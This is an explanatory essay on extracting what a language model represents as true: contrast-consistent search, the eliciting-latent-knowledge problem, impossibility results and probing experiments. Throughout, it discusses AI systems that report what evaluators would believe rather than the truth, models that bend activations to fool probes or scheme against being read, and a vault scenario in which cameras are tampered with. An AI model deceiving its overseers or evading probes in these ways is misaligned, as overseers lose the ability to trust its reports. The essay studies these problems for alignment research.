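# Narrowing to a few truth-like features in a language model and choosing among them with scarce trusted labels

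## The proposal: search without labels, then choose with a few bits

A large language model learns to predict text, some of which is false. Whatever the model outputs, its internal computations may carry information about whether a statement is true, and researchers have tried for several years to extract it. This is difficult because other properties of a statement almost always accompany truth. Most true statements are also ones that people believe and that a well-informed character would assert, so on ordinary questions a tool that detects one of these properties looks just like a tool that detects truth.

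In December 2022, Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed a way around this. An automatic search first narrows the possibilities to a handful of truth-like properties without using labels. A few bits of further information then identify the right one. If both stages work, people could learn what a model takes to be true on questions that no person can answer, while supplying almost no information themselves.

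### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the model's activations, and each can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that recurs in this research, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token because it can contain information from the whole text.

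A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation vector. A linear probe does little more than compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a standard version, which subtracts the average activation vector to get h, takes the dot product of h with a weight vector w, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

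p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w define a direction in the space. If true statements lie towards one end of it and false ones towards the other, w is a "truth direction". Researchers usually find w by supervised learning. For their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues fitted it on 1,116 correctly labelled statements about which country a city is in.

Contrast pairs make it possible to search for truth-like features without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Are cats mammals?", written once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and we can write both without knowing which. The model produces a vector for each text. The vectors differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true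 and the other false. To suppress the difference between "Yes" and "No", the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for the "No" vectors.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), then trains a probe on many such pairs to be consistent, meaning that its probabilities for the two halves add up to about 1, and confident, meaning that at least one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.96 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No" meets both conditions. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but not confident. Giving 0.03 to both also fails, because one of the two answers must be right and the probabilities should therefore add up to about 1.

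Swapping the numbers, to 0.05 for "Yes" and 0.96 for "No", satisfies CCS equally well. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so someone has to supply that one bit from elsewhere. Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better on the test set, so the "without supervision" in their title is slightly overstated, although they also sketch a way to determine the orientation from the logic of conjunctions.

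A bigger problem is that features other than truth can pass the same consistency checks. "Most people would say so" also gives confident, opposite answers to the two halves of the cat pair. A search like this therefore finds only candidate features, which are properties that a probe can read from the activations, that pass the consistency checks, and that might be truth. The two most important candidates are the truth feature, which tracks what the model represents as true, and the human-belief feature, which tracks what people, possibly well-informed people, would judge true. Both give the same answers about cats, but they give different answers where people are wrong or have no idea, which is where anyone would want to consult the model.

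### Why search without labels at all

Burns and colleagues point out that ordinary training can lead a model away from truth. A model trained to imitate human text can pick up common misconceptions, and a chatbot rewarded for engagement can learn compelling falsehoods. Training on people's ratings of the model's answers is the obvious alternative to searching without labels, but if answers are rewarded for looking right, the model can learn to produce false ones that raters cannot catch. Burns and colleagues add that a larger model probably won't fix these problems, since the fault lies in the training objective.

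Burns saw two bad outcomes for a model that knows more than its raters. Developers can restrict it to claims people can check and lose much of its value, or let it go beyond those claims and have no way to catch the false ones. A search that never uses human judgment isn't limited by what people can check. The procedure doesn't distinguish questions people can answer from questions they can't, so success on the answerable ones is at least some evidence about the rest.

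Burns himself saw a gap in this evidence. He guessed that the models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it, and that a separate truth feature would appear only in far more capable models. If he was right, experiments on the models of 2022 could not test whether the proposal can choose between those two features, which is its purpose.

Avoiding labels may also matter less than it seems. If truth lies along one simple direction, a supervised probe constrained to be simple should find it too, and if it doesn't, CCS with a linear probe would also struggle. On this view, the main question is how simply models represent truth, and anyone with good labels should use them, if only to check the result. Burns agreed with part of this but described a broader aim of combining enough properties of truth that only truth has them all.

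### The four hypotheses

Burns framed the argument around "GPT-n", an imagined later model that is still trained to predict text but has learned much that no human knows. The argument has four parts.

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. A method like CCS can find and list all of them.
3. One of them is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
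4. People can specify the few remaining bits, and can do so without labels.

The argument for expecting only a small number of truth-like features is that few would be useful for predicting text. For a random question, it may help a model to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so. It would seldom help to compute whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. To list the features, Burns suggested finding one, then searching for another that passes the same checks but does not correlate with the first, and so on until the search finds no more.

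Later work makes "few" harder to interpret. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They extracted several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false in all of these domains, and others that did so in only one. That makes more than two directions, but perpendicular directions can still give the same answers. If they always agree, there is nothing to choose between, however many there are.

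A bit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the remaining candidates. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit, choosing among eight takes three, and choosing among N takes log₂ N. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would be left at this stage, but he thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. Choosing from a list of a thousand is a small task compared with specifying 4,096 weights from scratch. He thought that narrowing the candidates this far might be almost the whole problem.

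The bit count measures information and is a poor guide to how many labels people will need. A trusted label is an answer that people know to be correct for reasons that don't depend on the model being examined. It supplies at most one bit, and none when all the candidates give the same answer. Even a million labels on questions like the one about cats would not distinguish the truth feature from the human-belief feature.

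Burns's fourth hypothesis was that tests on the model alone would be enough to choose among the candidates, without labels. He suggested tests such as checking which candidate stays confident on questions where people would have no idea, or how easily a simulated liar's lies can be predicted from the model's activations. Using a few trusted labels to choose is a variant of his proposal. It requires some input from people, but it bases the choice on evidence from outside the model.

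Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods similar to both versions. They hoped that an unsupervised search would find several salient concepts (ones that show strongly in the activations), including truth, and that labels from an easier task would help exclude the wrong ones. In one set-up, they scored 128 or 256 probe directions on an easy labeled dataset and combined them, giving more weight to those that scored better. These combinations sometimes beat the older methods, but never reliably. Because they blended the probes instead of choosing one, the result counts against the general hope more than against listing distinct candidates and eliminating them.

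### What the proposal takes for granted

Burns named two assumptions. One is that the model represents the truth of natural-language statements at all, which it might not. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero has superhuman concepts of its games, but nothing links those concepts to sentences. A language model could likewise contain knowledge that it never uses to work out whether a given sentence is true.

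Burns argued that a language model would represent truth because true text tends to appear alongside other true text. Given a list of very hard questions, each with its correct answer, a strong predictor should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To use that pattern, it has to represent that the text so far is true. Burns put roughly 75 to 80 percent on future models representing truth in this way even where people don't know the answer, but most of that probability came with the proviso that developers might first have to prompt the model suitably or adjust its training.

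Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a miniature world to test the mechanism. Each training text contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct; otherwise random substitutes replace both answers. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of text it is reading can predict the second one better, and with many possible answers the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

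H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when half the texts are true. A small transformer trained with ρ at 0.99 memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear separation between true and false texts appeared quite abruptly, but only after around 7,500 batches. It still appeared when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

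The same pressure seems to operate in a real model. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama3-8B assigned the correct answer in a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy in all of the model's middle and late layers. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events labeled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts, but such labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and an article that reports a cancelled meeting may say nothing untrue.

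In the miniature world, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in training. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect some truth-like feature, but not one that departs from the human consensus. Burns conceded something close to this when he said that, in many settings, training on prediction probably rewards a model only for tracking what generally accurate authors would write. He thought the exceptions, such as the list of hard questions with correct answers, would be enough.

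The presupposition looks weakest for harder statements. Poulis and colleagues measured probes by the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for simple facts about cities scored close to 1 from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes scored near 0 on negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared only in the middle layers. Counting was a bigger problem. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities lie in a given country scored 0.57 when the list grew to five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Results were similar for arithmetic with more than one operation.

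These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not check whether they could answer the questions, so some of the failures may come from questions they could not answer. But the 0.82 shows that the models did contain information about the answer that the simpler probe missed. A plan that finds its candidates on easy statements and relies on them for hard ones could miss such information too.

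Being able to read a feature from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the most general truth direction, performance got slightly worse, while pushing along domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers. The most general truth direction may therefore contribute little to the model's answers.

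The other assumption is that the model is not hiding its representations. This is narrower than assuming honesty, because the probe reads activations rather than outputs and so can still work on a model that outputs falsehoods. The proposal would fail if the activations themselves misled the probe. Burns set that case aside, and Canavan and colleagues also exclude scheming models that interfere with attempts to read them. Even without scheming, training a model to satisfy a probe can break the link between the probe and truth, and Burns agreed that his proposal as stated would not withstand such training.

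### What has to go right

With labels as the source of the last few bits, the whole chain runs as follows.

1. The model computes whether statements are true, including statements that no person can judge, and a simple probe can read the result.
2. Neither the model nor its training has bent the activations so as to fool probes.
3. The truth-like features that give different answers are few.
4. The search finds the truth feature along with its rivals.
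5. Someone settles which end of each direction means "true".
6. Someone finds inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree.
7. Trusted answers exist for enough of those inputs.
8. The candidate that wins on them goes on tracking truth where labels run out.

If the search misses the truth feature, the failure is harder to notice than one at any other step, because the later steps can still run normally. Suppose eight candidates each give a different pattern of yes-or-no answers to three questions, so that every possible pattern is covered. Trusted labels for those questions will then match exactly one candidate, even if none of the eight is the truth feature.

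## Why labels that people can check do not separate truth from informed human belief

Trusted labels may be unable to pick out the truth feature even when the search has found it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a year before Burns's proposal. They asked how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that people cannot see, a problem researchers call ELK after the report's title.

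### The guarded vault

The main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI model, the predictor, receives a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A planning algorithm then searches for actions that lead to footage people like, and some of those actions could interfere with the cameras. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The footage looks fine, but to predict it by modelling what happens in the vault, the predictor must represent the photograph internally.

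To get at that knowledge, developers add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to judge from the video. Two different kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A direct translator finds whatever in the internal state encodes the diamond's location and reports it. A human simulator recovers the predicted video and computes what a person watching it would conclude, which is correct in training because people judge those situations correctly. With the photograph in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

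The direct translator plays the part of the truth feature here, and the human simulator that of the human-belief feature.

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a conceivable situation in which it fails. Several of the builder's strategies use richer training data, and the breaker finds a counterexample to all of them. This standard is very strict, because a single conceivable failure, however unlikely, rules out a strategy. The game therefore shows that labels give no guarantee, but not that training would usually produce a human simulator. Burns, who took up a similar problem, said he was not aiming at the worst case.

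### Why the labels carry zero bits

The argument takes only a line or two of probability. Suppose that exactly one of two candidates, A and B, is the truth feature, and that a labeler who answers question x gets it wrong with probability ε. The label y then changes the odds between the candidates by the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(y | A is the truth feature) / P(y | B is the truth feature)

If A and B give the same answer to x, the top and bottom of this fraction are both 1 − ε when the label matches that answer and both ε when it doesn't. The ratio is therefore 1, and the label provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one such ratio per label, so someone who starts at even odds stays there however many labels of this kind they collect.

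Labels are still useful against candidate features that go wrong on questions people can check. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares two language models' answers to the question of what happens if you break a mirror. The weaker model correctly answered that the mirror is broken, while the more advanced one answered that you get seven years of bad luck. A feature that tracks popular superstition would fail on this question, and one careful label would count heavily against it. But labels cannot remove a feature that tracks the beliefs of people as well informed as the labelers.

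### When the labelers are wrong

So far the labels have been neutral. Once they contain mistakes, they can favor the wrong candidate.

Suppose people label 1,000 questions, and the truth feature and the human-belief feature agree on 980 of them. Those 980 labels can't help us choose between the features. On the other 20 questions, the features differ and the people are wrong, so all 20 labels match the human-belief feature and none match the truth feature. If the 980 labels are correct, the truth feature agrees with 98 percent of all the labels and the human-belief feature agrees with 100 percent.

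A careful statistician might do even worse than someone who just compares the scores. The labelers' overall error rate is 2 percent, but if the statistician assumes that errors fall at random, each of the 20 labels favors the human-belief feature by 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1. Together, the labels give odds of 49²⁰ to 1, or more than 10³³ to 1, in favor of this wrong candidate.

A feature that perfectly tracks what these labelers believe will match every label they give. On a yes-or-no question, it can differ from the truth only where they are wrong, so whenever they label a question on which the two differ, their label favors the human-belief feature. This would happen with any sample of questions, and collecting more of their labels would make the result look more secure. Their labels could favor truth only where the human-belief feature tracks them imperfectly, for instance because it follows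 the beliefs of a less informed public.

In general, if the labelers are right on r of the disagreement inputs and wrong on w of them, the evidence for truth is

(r − w) · log₂((1 − ε) / ε) bits.

The sign depends only on r and w, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a set of labels can be used to choose between the candidates. Labels that are wrong on 10 percent of all questions, but right on 15 of the 20 disagreement inputs, would favor truth by 15 to 5. Mistakes on the other inputs lower both candidates' scores equally. The ε in the formula should also be the error rate on disagreement inputs, which may be very different from the average. If that rate is 50 percent, even labels on the disagreement inputs carry no information about which candidate to choose.

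### Better judges move the boundary

Labelers could be experts instead of crowd workers, have more time, or use an AI assistant that points out things they missed. Each of these changes helps because it lets labelers check new questions, and the old human-belief feature will be wrong on some of them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate this with the planet Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. On the night of 22–23 September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. After that night, anyone with a good telescope could check a claim about Neptune's position by looking, which no one could have done before. Friedl and colleagues still think people will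 probably never be able to directly observe every fact they care about.

Having the same data as the AI doesn't always help either. In another of their examples, a drone streams all its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person who can't interpret the laser data. The drone's AI may therefore have a much better idea of the size and shape of nearby objects.

If assistance lets people label a larger set of questions correctly, the new labels can rule out the feature "what an unassisted person would say", but not "what an assisted person would say", which is right on the whole of the larger set and may fail beyond it. The same argument applies with a stronger judge. Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check greatly enlarge the set that people can label correctly, but other questions still fall outside it.

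This regress is less of a problem for Burns's proposal than for ELK's reporter. During training, a reporter can learn to simulate whichever judge supplies the labels, whereas a search over activations can return only features that the model already computes. A model trained on human text is likely to represent what textbooks say, but much less likely to represent what a chemist would conclude after an hour with a particular AI assistant. If the model has no such feature, labels slightly beyond ordinary human knowledge could be enough to rule out every candidate except truth. It seems reasonable to bet that models lack such features, but the assistant must not be the model under examination or closely related to it, because the labels would then no longer count as trusted.

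### The impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Friedl and colleagues turned the ELK argument into a theorem. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show causal influence. One node, D, is the AI's answer, and another, U, is the reward it receives in training. Arrows into D show what the AI can observe when it answers.

In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining (Y) influences those measurements, but Y is "latent" for the developers, meaning they never observe it. They therefore cannot make the reward (U) depend directly on Y, so no arrow runs from Y to U.

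An answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of Y. It is honest if it is the AI's own best guess:

honest answer = the y that maximizes Pr_A(Y = y | what the AI observes)

Here Pr_A is the probability under the AI's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on a linesman who is 99 percent accurate but wrong this time. For a capable enough AI whose observations determine the answer, the honest answer is also the true one. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem like a way to produce honesty.

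The alternative is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the evaluator's best guess about Y instead of its own. This generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be people. The main theorem concerns agents that are "robustly capable" on the training distributions, meaning they earn the highest possible expected reward under each one. The theorem has four conditions.

1. The reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
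2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under any training distribution.
3. It does make mistakes under at least one distribution outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so that for all the developers know it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing two goals: giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would give. The same behavior is optimal for both goals throughout training (condition 2), but the optimal behaviors differ somewhere outside it (condition 3). An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore fully capable on the training distributions, so training may produce it (condition 4).

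A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The 20-to-0 case is an example, but here the simulator is certain rather than just possible. Mistakes that the AI cannot predict are less harmful, and honesty may remain the best policy. The theorem needs the extra assumptions that there is a single decision with a single reward, that the best policy changes with circumstances, and that the answer does not affect the reward by changing anything else in the world. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" such environments.

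Both results also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, though a predictor might have no variable that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's ELK work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Assuming shared variables sets that difficulty aside. This makes the negative result stronger, because it shows that training can go wrong even without this problem.

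However, the theorem depends almost entirely on the fourth condition, that the procedure might return anything that fits the data. If something bad fits the data, the procedure might return it. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome, and "impossibility" means only that no such strategy is certain to succeed. The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator is right everywhere, which is hopeless in practice, or if the training procedure favors honest agents over simulators that perform equally well.

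The theorem also doesn't rule out using evidence from inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan that starts by monitoring training to detect structure as the model acquires it. Burns's search also uses activations, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. But a final step that ranks candidates only by their agreement with labels cannot distinguish between candidates with equal scores, which is condition 4 in a different setting.

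### The reply from simplicity

Christiano himself gave the main reply when he discussed Burns's work. If a model represents truth linearly, a probe can read it with one dot product. Almost all the cheating strategies in the ELK report are far more complicated than that. A human simulator, for example, has to recover the evidence, model a person's reasoning about it and report the conclusion. A fitting procedure that penalizes complexity would therefore select the truth feature, even though the labels fit both equally well.

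Under the zero-bit argument, the procedure's starting preference still decides between the candidates, because the final odds equal the starting odds when every likelihood ratio is 1. If the procedure halves a candidate's starting weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, a truth feature that is ten bits simpler than its rival starts at odds of 1,024 to 1, and uninformative labels leave those odds unchanged.

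Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would remain simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time after models passed human level. He was less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims made in ordinary language so simply.

The comparison may also overstate how complex the human simulator is. It assumes that the truth feature is already in the activations, while the reporter must simulate human belief from scratch. That assumption fits the vault example, where the predictor models video. But a language model is trained to predict what people write, so it may already have computed what people believe. If human belief is also a single direction, the reporter can read it with one dot product too, and simplicity hardly favors either candidate. Burns's guess about the models of 2022 supports this possibility, as does the miniature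 world of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the "true" answer was the most frequent one.

Evidence on how training handles wrong labels is mixed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some but not all of the weaker model's errors. Simplicity can favor errors, however. Harris and colleagues suggest that systematic errors such as flattery persist because a simple rule ("agree with the user") predicts them well.

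### A test on "quirky" models

A direct test needs a model that computes the right answer while something else also fits the available labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further). The model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic error when it contains "Bob". For example, when checking addition with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When asked with "Bob" in the prompt whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, it answers based only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

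They did this for 12 datasets and eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, making 96 quirky models. They also ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty. Sums ranked as harder when the smaller of the two numbers was larger, and questions about cities ranked as harder when the city had fewer inhabitants. They treated the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

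In the key experiment, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The training labels fit at least two features, "this answer is correct" and "this is what the model is about to output", which match for Alice but differ for Bob. By the zero-bit argument, the labels could not distinguish these features, so any consistent preference for one had to come from the probes and the way the model arranges its activations.

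The probes mostly followed the correct answer. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on the same questions, which served as the floor. The ceiling was 0.87, the score of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts. Mallen and colleagues report the share of this gap that a probe recovers:

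share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the best method, this came to 75 percent. The figure was 89 percent when the method did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions. The average covers results from 40 percent on science questions to 92 percent on judging the sentiment of reviews. The measure is unreliable on two datasets, about capital cities and authors, because the models barely learned Bob's errors and the floor is almost equal to the ceiling.

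Probes on middle layers tended to follow the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the training distribution. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels from Bob's contexts.

CCS did worse than the supervised methods and recovered 54 percent. With all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15 percent, even with correct labels to settle the orientation bit. This is some evidence against Burns's argument, because adding the kind of questions that people can't label made the search worse. In its favor, CCS rarely tracked the model's output instead of the correct answer.

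The experiment supports the simplicity reply against one kind of rival, a rule learned late in training. The models learned Bob's errors in a brief fine-tuning that, in most runs, changed the weights only slightly, whereas their knowledge of arithmetic or geography came largely from much longer training beforehand. We might therefore expect the correct answer to stay easy to read while Bob's rule sits in the later layers. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76 to 69 percent, on a slightly smaller group of models. Human belief, by contrast, is present in every document from the start of a language model's training.

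The test also does not show whether the probes found truth or "what Alice would say". Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers from Alice on both easy and hard questions, so a feature for her opinion would have scored the same as a feature for truth on both. The hard questions were hard only relative to the others in the dataset, and the experimenters knew the answers, which they needed to score the probes. In a closer imitation of ELK, Alice would be right on easy questions but share a common human mistake on hard ones.

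### Extrapolating from weaker to stronger judges

Even if every available evaluator has limits, telling the model what those limits are might help. Harris and colleagues tried this in August 2026 with evaluation-conditioned training, which pairs each training example with a description of the evaluator who supplied the feedback. When people later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. The hope is that the model has learned how answers change with the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

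In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each article was labeled with its viewpoint. They then asked the model for answers under the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An automated judge rated 64.8 percent of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0 percent. The labels therefore offset slightly less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

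In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned a reward of s, the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and was described in the prompt. After training, when Harris and colleagues described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions. The 21.6 percent is an average over nine training runs, three of which kept the original model's tendency to agree.

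Neither experiment required the model to go beyond a mistake that all its judges shared. The four political viewpoints lie on both sides of neutrality, so the unbiased label corresponds to a position between them. In the arithmetic task, the reward already favored the correct answer whenever s was below 1, and the zero-suggestibility evaluator only went further in that direction. If all the judges shared a mistake, the zero-bit argument would apply to the judges as well as to the questions. Feedback from every judge in training could fit both "what is true" and "what people imagine an ideal judge would say", and the two could still differ when the prompt describes an ideal judge.

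## Finding candidates by repeated and orthogonalized probing

We can choose between the truth feature and the human-belief feature only if the search has returned both, but a run of CCS returns only one probe. The simplest ways to find more candidates are to rerun CCS from a new starting point or to rerun it while excluding the directions it has already found. A more recent method replaces the training with a single calculation that scores every direction. How well these methods work depends on what CCS rewards.

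### The loss that CCS minimizes

For contrast pair i, let x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ be the activation vectors for the "Yes" and "No" texts, with each group's average subtracted. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the vectors, but found that the method works without this step.

A linear probe with weights θ and offset b then turns the two vectors into two probabilities, p⁺ = σ(θ · x⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ · x⁻ + b). Its loss on the pair is

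L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss and the second the confidence loss. CCS averages L over all the pairs and adjusts θ and b step by step to make the average as small as possible. For the pair about cats, four possible outputs give these losses:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
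| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.8836 | 0.0009 | 0.8845 |

A probe that ignores its input and always outputs p has a loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which has a minimum of 0.20 at p = 0.4.

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which comes to 0.955 in the first row, and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this rule simplifies a great deal. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which happens exactly when

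θ · (x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

The answer depends only on which side of a plane the difference between the two vectors falls. Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-or-no questions, CCS outputs looked much more confident on activations from the encoder (the first half of a question-answering model) than on those from the decoder (the second half), but they were right 52 percent of the time for the encoder and 98 percent for the decoder.

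The confidence loss does much more than rule out the useless answer of 0.5 to everything, which is the purpose Burns and colleagues gave for it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, with one of the two loss terms removed. They used five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87 and 100 percent. With only the confidence loss (in a slightly modified, symmetric form), average accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent. With only the consistency loss, it was between 60 and 70 percent, and blocking the useless answer by other means didn't fix this.

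This happens because consistency is easy to achieve. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, both halves of every pair get a score near zero, so both probabilities are near 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore selects for features that are both consistent and salient, but nothing in the loss makes truth the most salient one.

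### New starting points

CCS starts from random weights, so different runs can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times on each problem and kept the run with the lowest loss. Keeping all ten would give a list of candidates without extra training.

The list would usually be short, because repeated probes tend to find similar directions. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude. Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes on each problem and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.88 on UnifiedQA (a question-answering model) and DeBERTa (a text-classification model). The average was only 0.53 on GPT-Neo, an early open text generator, but CCS also failed there, scoring 55 percent, one point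 below probes with random weights.

Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs per dataset show a similar pattern. On Amazon reviews, with activations taken at the answer itself, every run scored 94 percent. On SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the runs ranged from 49 to 90 percent, and on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, from 51 to 68. So new starts sometimes find a different direction, mostly on datasets where CCS is unreliable. Where CCS works well, they tend to find the same salient direction again, and could miss a less salient candidate no matter how many are run.

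### Recursive CCS

The alternative is to forbid the search from returning to the same place. Nora Belrose suggested a procedure for this, which Fabien Roger named Recursive CCS:

1. Run CCS and record its direction as a vector w₁ of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector, replacing x with x − (w₁ · x) w₁.
3. Run CCS on what remains, which gives a direction w₂ perpendicular to w₁.
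4. Remove w₂ as well, and continue.

*Null It Out* (2020) used an earlier, supervised version of the idea to delete a protected attribute, such as gender, from the vectors a classifier works with. After the method removed the direction that one linear classifier had found, a new classifier could often still recover the attribute from what was left. The method therefore repeatedly trained a classifier and removed its direction, with each direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

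Roger published his experiments in March 2023 as *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He used two models from Burns's experiments, the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. He kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe scored at least 90 percent, so that any failure would be due to the search.

He first measured the accuracy of probes with random, untrained weights, a check that Burns and colleagues had left out. On some of the easier datasets, these probes averaged 75 percent. The scoring accounts for part of this, because it reverses all of a probe's answers when fewer than half are right. But that alone would lift random guessing only slightly above 50 percent, so information about the right answer must be spread widely enough through the activations for a random direction to pick some of it up. One of the inventors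 of CCS replied that going from 75 to 95 percent still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues later measured average accuracies of 64 percent for random probes, 71 for CCS and 87 for supervised probes.

Roger then ran 20 rounds of Recursive CCS on all the datasets together. If CCS had found the only direction that separates true from false, the second probe should have been no more accurate than guessing. On UnifiedQA, accuracy went from 92 percent to 91. Accuracy across the datasets fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, and it fell least on UnifiedQA.

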